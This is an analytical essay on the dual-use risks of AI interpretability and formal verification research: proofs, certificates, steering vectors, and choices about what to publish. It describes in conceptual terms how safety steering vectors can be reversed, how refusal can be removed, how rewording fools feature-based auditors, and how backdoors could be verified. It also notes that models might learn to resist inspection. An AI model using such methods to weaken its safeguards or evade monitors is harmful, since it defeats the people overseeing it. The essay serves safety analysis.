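The shorter proofs guarantee less because they use worst-case bounds for whatever they skip. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on y. The first term is 10 when y is 0 and 0 when y is 1, and the second is 0 when y is 0 and 10 when y is 1. The sum is always 10, but a proof that minimises each term separately can guarantee only 0. The refinement in the table moves the shared dependence on y into one of the terms before minimising, which raises the guarantee to 10 in this example.

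*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, presents compact proofs as a way to test an explanation of a model. It notes that a tight guarantee and a short proof are competing goals. A better explanation can ease this conflict. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues obtained higher guarantees when their simplified description fit the model more closely.

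### What a proof gives an adversary

If a proof covers every input in a set, an adversary who reads it learns only that the set contains no failures. But the guarantee of 95.3 per cent leaves about 787,000 sequences uncovered, and the models get only about 13,000 of these wrong on average. Because the proof works case by case, its calculations show which sequences are uncovered, and all the errors must be among them. Someone choosing from all sequences at random would need about 1,250 attempts to find an error, but only about 59 if they chose from the uncovered ones. A developer looking for errors to fix would have the same advantage.

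*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows a comparable problem in image recognition, where a certificate guarantees that a classifier will give the same answer for every image within a certain distance of a given one. Attackers can use certificates to find less noticeable changes that fool the classifier, so publishing certificates can reduce security. The paper recommends keeping them confidential. A certificate also doesn't show whether someone has already tampered with the image, because an altered image can receive one too.

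A failed attempt at a proof can help an attacker more directly. The statement that a property P holds for every input in a set S is false exactly when some input violates it:

$$\neg\,\big(\forall x \in S:\ P(x)\big) \iff \exists x \in S:\ \neg P(x)$$

Many verification programs therefore look for a proof and a counterexample at the same time. In the annual competition for such programs, each is worth 10 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). If the property is safety, a counterexample shows a developer what to repair and an attacker what to exploit. The program is dual-use in this sense, but its user can't choose the answer, and an attacker finds nothing to exploit when the property holds.

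A proof can also certify a harmful property. Gross and colleagues' method works for any measure of performance that has a formal definition, so it could equally show how reliably a model gives wrong answers. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a program that bounds the probability that a language model's response to a given prompt will meet a stated condition. It explores possible responses one word fragment at a time and keeps track of the probability that remains unresolved. Suppose that responses with a total probability of 0.70 turn out to be refusals, 0.05 turn out not to be, and 0.25 are unresolved. Then

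$$0.70 \le P(\text{refusal}) \le 0.95$$

and, by the same calculation,

$$0.05 \le P(\text{no refusal}) \le 0.30$$

A defender would read the first line and an attacker the second. But a certificate of harm is usually less useful than a certificate of safety, because an attacker often needs only one harmful answer. The exception is someone who needs the harm to be reliable, such as a person who plants a backdoor and wants to be sure it will work. Even then, the proof only confirms that the backdoor works, and the person has to create it by other means.

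### The understanding behind the proof

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs both require and provide more understanding of the model. Someone could use that understanding to make the model do the opposite, even if the proof itself can't be used that way. In their models, a single component, about 600 times as strong as the next one, accounts for nearly all of the preference for larger numbers. If someone reversed its sign, the model should give the most weight to the smallest number and copy that instead of the largest. This follows from the researchers' description of the mechanism, not from an experiment.

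The reversed model would probably be less accurate at finding the smallest number than the original is at finding the largest, though this wouldn't matter to a saboteur who only wanted wrong answers. The original models don't reliably copy numbers below about 7. This hardly affects their accuracy, because the largest of four numbers is that low in only about one sequence in 7,000, but the smallest is that low in 37 per cent of sequences.

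Checking every input reveals none of this, since it treats the model as a black box. The proofs that are practical for larger problems are therefore also the ones most likely to show how to change the model. Keeping the proof private would avoid this, but then outsiders couldn't check it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme at the British government agency ARIA, Ammann suggests a possible solution: certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information. Adapting existing techniques to do this at the necessary scale will take further research.

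### A proof about one set of weights

Each of Gross and colleagues' proofs has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates a model's accuracy, whatever its weights. The second is the result of running that calculation on one model. If someone edits a fact in the model or trains it further, the argument still holds but the result may not. The proof doesn't cover a steered model either, because the calculation didn't include the steering vector.

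A developer can repeat the calculation after every update, which takes little compute for models this small. Someone who downloads the weights to remove a safeguard has no reason to repeat it. A proof about an open-weight model therefore protects people who run the original but doesn't stop others from running a changed version.

With a closed model, outsiders can't easily tell which weights the provider is using. Ammann notes that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to trust that it "actually pertains to the system in question". Even an honest provider may run something slightly different from what the verifier analysed. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers. An input very close to the boundary between two answers can get either one, depending on the software.

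Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result, so a verifier should answer only if its result is more than about 94 per cent likely to be correct. But when a verifier reports that a property holds, the organisers usually don't know whether it does, and they reject the result only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists one verifier with 437 results that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. It describes a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers to produce a proof when they report that a property holds.

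### How far proofs have scaled

The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was what they call structureless noise. Any description of a network leaves small errors unexplained. These mostly don't accumulate in practice, but a proof must allow for the worst possible combination unless that can be ruled out. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately before multiplying them, the proven limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

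*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove another obstacle, which is that researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features, and shows how to derive a proof from it. If ε is the guaranteed limit on the error at layer l, then

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l$$

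where K is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and τ is the error that the description adds there. With invented values of K = 2 and τ = 0.01 at every layer, the limit after ten layers is 10.23, more than a thousand times the error from a single layer.

The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They got informative limits for some individual layers but none for the whole model. Training the crosscoder differently made its features interact less, which reduces one source of error. The method is general in principle, but the researchers say it isn't yet practical for large models.

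Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also work one layer at a time. They study sparse autoencoders and similar networks, which researchers read in place of the model. In their opening example, an auditor blocks a request because the active features concern culturing a pathogen. After a small change to its wording, the active features concern workplace culture, and the auditor allows the request.

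To find out how far such a substitute can depart from the model, Ladner and Althoff consider a whole region of activations around a sentence and its paraphrases. An attack that finds a large discrepancy shows that the maximum is at least that large, and a proof shows that it can't exceed some higher value:

$$\underline{\delta} \le \delta^{*} \le \bar{\delta}$$

Training the substitute with verification in mind lowered the proven limit by about 90 per cent in one layer of GPT-2. Even so, the researchers could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would survive the changes in wording. The model may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases.

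To cover a whole model, each layer's verified output region has to fit inside the next layer's input region. At the layer Ladner and Althoff examined, the regions were still about five times too small. They acknowledge that their findings could help someone make an interpretation misleading, but they think disclosure is clearly beneficial because the same insight lets practitioners certify when to trust an interpretation.

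*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds the parts of a vision model responsible for a behaviour and proves that they agree with the full model throughout a continuous range of inputs. *BEAVER* handles language models, but its guarantee covers one prompt at a time. This work is still far from proving that a modern chatbot is safe for every prompt.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases, which might scale better. But that would give up much of what makes a proof one-sided, because an adversary looks for atypical cases.

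### Stating what safety means

Even a perfect verifier needs an exact statement to prove. "Never helps anyone build a weapon" is much harder to define formally than "returns the largest of four numbers." The definition would have to cover every wording of a request and distinguish dangerous help from ordinary chemistry lessons. It might also have to describe what people would do with the answer.

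A definition that is easy to state may not measure what matters. Ladner and Althoff considered measuring how stable a substitute's features are under small changes to the input. They point out that a substitute whose features never changed would score perfectly, even if the model it was supposed to explain were unsafe.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a framework with three components: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The verifier's guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification. The world model doesn't have to be complete, but it should include every effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

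Critics doubt that anyone can build such a world model for the dangers that matter most. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong guarantees. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in biology. This objection is strongest for open-ended uses, because a narrower proof, such as one that software will never exceed a set limit on a machine, needs a much smaller model of the world.

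Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI have partly adapted to this difficulty. ARIA originally planned to build support for deploying powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". In a revised version of the plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on verifying what AI systems produce, starting with software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, with £22 million in funding, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware.

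Ammann's reply to the problem of scale is that AI can do the hard work of finding a proof, while a small, trusted program checks it. People then don't have to trust the AI, but they still have to trust the specification, and Ammann expects them to concentrate their scrutiny there. Formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, have already withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. Such proofs used to become much harder as systems grew, and Ammann is betting that AI will change that.

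This reply makes the specification problem easier, because a secure program is simpler to define than a safe conversation. But it leaves open whether the AI system itself is safe. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on AI safety, partly because developers who limited themselves to it would fall behind those building more general systems.

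Verifying software also raises the problem of counterexamples again, since a failed proof may expose a flaw that attackers can exploit. ARIA's tools will be open source or permissively licensed by default, so attackers could run them too. Defenders who control a program can keep changing it until the proof succeeds. Attackers can't invalidate the proof without altering the program, but they can look for other programs whose owners haven't used the tools.

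## What authors of steering research publish and what they withhold

Researchers who publish a steering method can't choose who will use it. Many AI papers now end with a short statement on ethics or wider impact that describes how someone might misuse the work and what the researchers have done about it. The statements in a few 2026 papers illustrate several ways of handling the problem, but they don't show how common each one is, partly because researchers who saw no danger may have written nothing about it.

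### Exchanging the examples

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, by Hirofumi Morise of the Japanese company Ricoh, concedes most plainly that people can apply a safety direction with the opposite sign. Morise built a vector to steer a model away from harmful answers. Another language model scored the answers to jailbreak prompts from 0 to 5 on 11 aspects of safety, and steering raised the average from about 4.6 to 4.8.

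Someone with the opposite aim could do more than reverse this vector. The method starts from a set A of harmful responses and a set B of harmless ones, and records how often each feature of a sparse autoencoder is active in each set. If D measures how much two such records differ, and Y is the record for the steered model, the method looks for a vector that increases

$$J = D(A, Y) - D(B, Y)$$

J grows as the model becomes less like the harmful examples and more like the harmless ones. Exchanging the two sets gives

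$$D(B, Y) - D(A, Y) = -J$$

One version of the method is based only on the effect of very small pushes, so the exchange simply reverses the vector. A second version also accounts for how the effect changes as the push grows, so after the exchange it would produce a new vector fitted to the harmful examples. Reversing a vector often produces only a rough opposite, but an attacker with the method doesn't need to rely on reversal.

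Morise recommends standard safeguards, such as checking a model's answers after it writes them. These work when the operator wants them to, but someone running a private copy of an open-weight model can leave them out.

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) restrict the purpose of what they release. They study diffusion language models, which revise all parts of a text together over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Different qualities form at different times. In one model, the features for topic had completed half their growth after 2 per cent of the steps, while those for sentiment took 23 per cent. They therefore steer mainly while the quality they want is forming, which disturbs the text less.

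Their impact statement warns that someone with white-box access could make a model's output biased or deceptive while keeping it fluent, "in ways simple prompting cannot". They say they release no models, datasets or steering programs "targeting harmful attributes". This keeps a finished tool for deception out of the paper, but the method itself has no connection to any particular attribute. In a simplified case where a push costs the same at every step, the advantage of the best schedule over an even one is

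$$\rho^2 = \frac{T \sum_t s_t^2}{\left(\sum_t s_t\right)^2}$$

T is the number of steps, and s is how much a small push at a given step changes the attribute. ρ is how many times further the best schedule moves the attribute for the same total disturbance. If only one step in four has any effect, ρ² is 4, so the best schedule moves the attribute twice as far. The calculation depends on when an attribute forms, whatever the attribute is.

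To steer towards a different attribute, a user has to supply texts that have it and texts that lack it. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used positive and negative film reviews, and formal and informal writing. They steered two models towards formality and the other two towards informality, choosing for each the direction that left more room for change. Someone with a collection of deceptive and honest texts could follow the same procedure.

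The results only partly support the warning about fluent manipulation. The researchers compared steering with an ordinary written instruction in two models. The table gives a classifier's confidence that the text shows the attribute and a language model's rating of fluency, both averaged over three attributes.

| Model and method | Confidence that the attribute is present | Fluency, from 1 to 5 |
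|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, no intervention | 35% | 3.6 |
| LLaDA, instruction | 64% | 3.2 |
| LLaDA, steering | 85% | 3.0 |
| DREAM, no intervention | 31% | 3.8 |
| DREAM, instruction | 54% | 3.6 |
| DREAM, steering | 99% | 2.2 |

Steering controlled the attributes much better than an instruction did, but it made the text less fluent, severely so in DREAM. The new schedule helped more in a smaller model, where it reduced perplexity (a measure of how unnatural a text is, as scored by another language model) from 86 to 60 with almost no loss of control, compared with 46 for unsteered text. This improvement is the paper's main contribution, and it would also help a manipulator whose readers might notice clumsy text.

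### Withholding the vectors

Goyal and Daumé found that steering against over-refusal makes models easier to jailbreak. They promise to release all the code needed to replicate and extend their results, but not the "specific intervention parameters that could weaken deployed models' safeguards". They also leave out examples of the models' harmful answers and report only overall safety scores.

Code that can replicate a result can usually also recreate whatever produced it. Goyal and Daumé learned their vectors from 256 training examples, using public datasets and public models with at most 8 billion parameters. For the simplest of their five methods, recreating a vector only requires computing a difference of averages. Anyone with the hardware to use the vector can also make it. Goyal and Daumé were trying to preserve refusal, so an attacker could also choose examples that weaken it more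 directly.

The finding about jailbreaks may be more useful to an attacker than the vectors, but developers also need it to know to test for jailbreaks after steering. Goyal and Daumé say they published it to inform researchers of the risk. Developers lose almost nothing without the vectors, but they would have had a false sense of safety if Goyal and Daumé had withheld the finding.

Withholding a finished product may still stop people who wouldn't run the code themselves. People want such products, including the models without a refusal direction that Ko tested. But withholding another one makes little difference where a similar version is already available.

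Leaving out harmful answers is meant to avoid spreading dangerous information, but it also prevents readers from inspecting the answers behind the scores. Goyal and Daumé scored answers by searching for typical refusal phrases and using a classifier from Meta that detects harmful text. Readers would have to rerun the experiments to find out how often either method was wrong.

Withholding a research product gives more protection when it is harder for others to reproduce. Steering vectors take little computing to make, but other products of interpretability research take a lot. One example is cross-layer transcoders, networks that stand in for parts of a model and are easier to read. Barez and colleagues note that training them for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. Keeping one of these private would be a real obstacle to an attacker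 with a small budget.

Withholding a trained sparse autoencoder would hinder a university group trying to audit the model as much as someone trying to misuse it. Morise trained one for a Llama model on about 77 million sets of activations, but could test the method on a Gemma model with autoencoders that were already public. Withholding therefore tends to prevent misuse best when the product is hard to reproduce, which is also when other researchers most need it. An exception would be something that is hard to reproduce but has little protective use, such as a jailbreak that took months to find and that the developer has already been told about privately.

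### The argument from simpler attacks

Some authors argue that their work adds little danger because attackers have easier options. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to trace how information moves through a model as it processes one prompt. In the main example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". The method finds which parts of the model supply the information that makes later parts attend to the right name.

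In their impact statement, they say the method needs white-box access and so enables no new attacks on closed models. They acknowledge that people could use interpretability findings to locate and alter the safety mechanisms of open-weight models, but consider this threat "already dominated by simpler weight-edit and fine-tuning attacks", which their method doesn't materially advance.

The statement doesn't put a cost on those attacks, and the argument depends on it. If the cheapest existing attack costs c and the new one costs c′, the new one saves an attacker

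$$\max(0,\ c - c') \le c$$

For refusals that come from safety training, c is very small, because Arditi and colleagues' method costs a few dollars and does little damage to the model. Even a perfect new method could save an attacker very little, so Franco and colleagues are probably right about refusal in today's ordinary open-weight models.

The argument is weaker for safeguards that take more work to defeat, such as Orgad and colleagues' deletion of the weights behind harmful answers. If developers build safeguards that are harder to undo, c rises and a detailed map of the safeguard could save an attacker much more work, so a paper that adds no danger today could add some later.

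Anyone who tampers with a model also risks being discovered. When Franco and colleagues removed some of the signals they had traced, the models' ability to choose the right name often changed measurably, although the activations kept almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 0.99. If safety mechanisms are equally easy to isolate, an edit based on such a trace might be harder to notice than ordinary further training. This is a guess, because the researchers tested language tasks in small models, not safety.

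Another difficulty appears when many papers use the same argument. Arditi and colleagues defended their method in this way in 2024, by comparing it with further training. Two years later, Franco and colleagues can point to weight edits as well. Suppose that each of five papers cuts the cost of an attack by 30 per cent. What remains is

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

of the original cost. Each group could truthfully say that its own paper changed little, but together they would have removed 83 per cent of the cost. This is a reason for the field to consider the total effect of what it publishes. It isn't much of a reason for the sixth group to stay silent, because its silence wouldn't make the earlier attacks expensive again.

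A method that gives attackers nothing new is worth publishing if it gives defenders something they can't easily get elsewhere. Franco and colleagues expect their method to help with auditing and debugging. Tracing one prompt in the two smallest models took 5 to 10 seconds on ordinary processors, and tracing one in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters took about a minute on a specialised chip. An automated system then described each signal in plain language, and the descriptions passed a statistical test for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31 per cent in Gemma.

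Franco and colleagues worry more about people trusting these descriptions too much than about attackers using the method. They recommend checking the descriptions before relying on them, especially where safety or legal compliance is at stake. The method's defensive value is therefore also uncertain, particularly in larger models.

Their point about white-box access is sound for direct use, but knowledge gained from one model can sometimes guide attacks on another. The limit also becomes less reassuring as open-weight models become more capable, because someone could do more harm with an altered version of a more capable model.

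### Restrictions that a host can enforce

A company could also let people steer a model without giving them its weights, by running the model itself and offering the controls through a website. The company can then enforce rules that researchers can't enforce by publishing a paper, such as blocking certain features, limiting the strength of steering or refusing to show harmful answers.

Blocking features is hard because steering works in both directions. A list of forbidden features would have to cover reductions as well as increases. Otherwise, a user who couldn't strengthen a feature for violence might still be able to weaken one for refusal.

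A feature's name is also a poor guide to its effects. Morise examined the ten most influential features in the safety vector. Four responded to text about dangerous subjects or to phrases that signal compliance or refusal, such as "I cannot provide a". The other six mostly responded to ordinary conversational phrases, such as "Thank you for sharing". A host that blocked only features with alarming descriptions would probably leave those six available. *The Rogue Scalpel* likewise found that steering with innocuous features could make models answer harmful requests.

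Checking the model's answers seems more promising, since the host doesn't have to predict what each feature will do. Morise recommends this kind of safeguard, and users can't remove it when the host runs it. If the model is open-weight, though, users with the skill and hardware can download it and steer it privately, so the host's rules mainly affect everyone else.

### Openness with exceptions

Barez and colleagues discuss the problem in more detail than any of these impact statements. Their survey classes malicious use of interpretability as a current risk, whereas it expects silent failures of interpretability tools in deployed systems in the near term. They advise researchers to weigh the possible harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviours, and to withhold them "when warranted". If an analysis shows how a deployed model fails, they want researchers to work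 with the developer on a fix before releasing the analysis.

Yet they reject dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research itself. They argue that advances in understanding complex systems have often helped both attackers and defenders, and that openness lets other people check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They compare interpretability to red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to improve it.

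These positions are compatible if the restrictions apply to details about particular safeguards and the methods stay public. The survey follows this approach, providing code that reproduces key findings from the methods it covers. It explains steering with a protective example, in which a medical chatbot tells a patient who fainted to go to hospital but backs down when the patient blames stress. To correct this, a developer computes a steering vector from statements that hold to an assessment and statements that abandon it. Swapping the two groups would produce a vector for backing down, so anyone who publishes the first procedure also publishes the second.

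The phrase "when warranted" leaves the hard decision to each author. Barez and colleagues' advice to contact the developer is more specific, but it assumes that one developer is responsible for the problem and can fix it. Arditi and colleagues could have notified the developers of all 13 models they studied, but there was no known repair to wait for, and a repair wouldn't have reached copies that people had already downloaded. Private disclosure suits a specific flaw in a closed model much better than it suits a general method.

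Barez and colleagues also suggest testing a system before deployment against attackers who know everything about its safeguards. This resembles Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. In a closed model, the weights and the details of any private monitoring can serve as the key. An open-weight model has no key, because an attacker has everything that makes it refuse. Its safeguards would have to survive deliberate changes to the model, or protect against misuse without depending on the model at all.

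The survey further recommends combining several independent safeguards of different kinds. If two safeguards each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their failures are unrelated, together they miss

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

or 1 per cent. If the same attacks defeat both, they still miss 10 per cent. A model's refusals and a probe that reads the same internal signal might fail together in this way, so publishing an analysis of that signal would weaken two defences at once. A filter that reads only the finished answer is more likely to fail independently.

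For knowledge editing, Barez and colleagues emphasise access control and auditability, which would let an organisation limit who can change a model and trace what they changed. Their example of a protective edit removes a hidden trigger that makes a web service reveal an administrator's password. A malicious employee could use the same kind of edit to plant such a trigger. Good records would help the organisation find the trigger, but they wouldn't help someone who downloads an altered model from a stranger.

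Barez and colleagues warn that once interpretability methods are in use or available online, sufficiently capable models may learn to represent information in ways that resist inspection. This is speculative, but it would make the details of how auditors detect deception more sensitive than steering vectors. Those details are also among the results that other auditors most want to see.

### Three responses and their assumptions

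Researchers who accept that a method is dual-use can reasonably publish it openly, withhold particular products, or spend more of their effort on auditing and verification, depending on their assumptions.

| Response | Assumption about access | Who needs to act on a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Publish openly | Attackers can't alter the model, or already have an equally cheap way to do it | Developers and outside researchers who can improve the safeguards |
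| Withhold particular products | Attackers can alter the model but can't cheaply make the missing product themselves | The developer, if the authors share it privately |
| Shift effort to auditing or verification | Auditors or verifiers get enough access, and people who would misuse it don't | Someone who can repair the model or stop its release |

The assumption behind open publication largely holds for the refusal direction in ordinary open-weight models, because easy attacks are already public. Defenders can also use the findings, though mostly in future models. The case for openness is less clear when a paper explains how to defeat a new safeguard that nobody has broken. Delaying publication could give developers time to fix the weakness, if they have a way to do so.

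Withholding steering vectors usually doesn't keep them from others, because anyone with the code, the data and the model can recreate them. Withholding is more likely to work for trained networks that are expensive to reproduce, or for details about a closed model that outsiders couldn't obtain. Authors could also share sensitive results only with selected researchers. This would allow some independent scrutiny, but someone would have to decide who qualifies.

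Shifting effort from steering to auditing changes which research people do, but existing steering methods remain available. It may also reduce the supply of new steering methods less than it seems to, because auditors use steering themselves. Its effectiveness also depends on what happens after an audit. An auditor who finds a fault but can't require a repair has to rely on the developer's goodwill or on publicity, and publicity again raises the question of what to publish.

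Barez and colleagues treat how to allocate effort as a separate problem from dual use. They want investment spread across interpretability, behavioural testing, training, monitoring and governance, and they ask funders to estimate how much safety a large interpretability project would add compared with other uses of the money. Funders could include misuse in that estimate by asking how much a project would improve on the tools that attackers and defenders already have. A more efficient way to remove refusals would rate poorly if it added little for defenders, even if it also added little for attackers.
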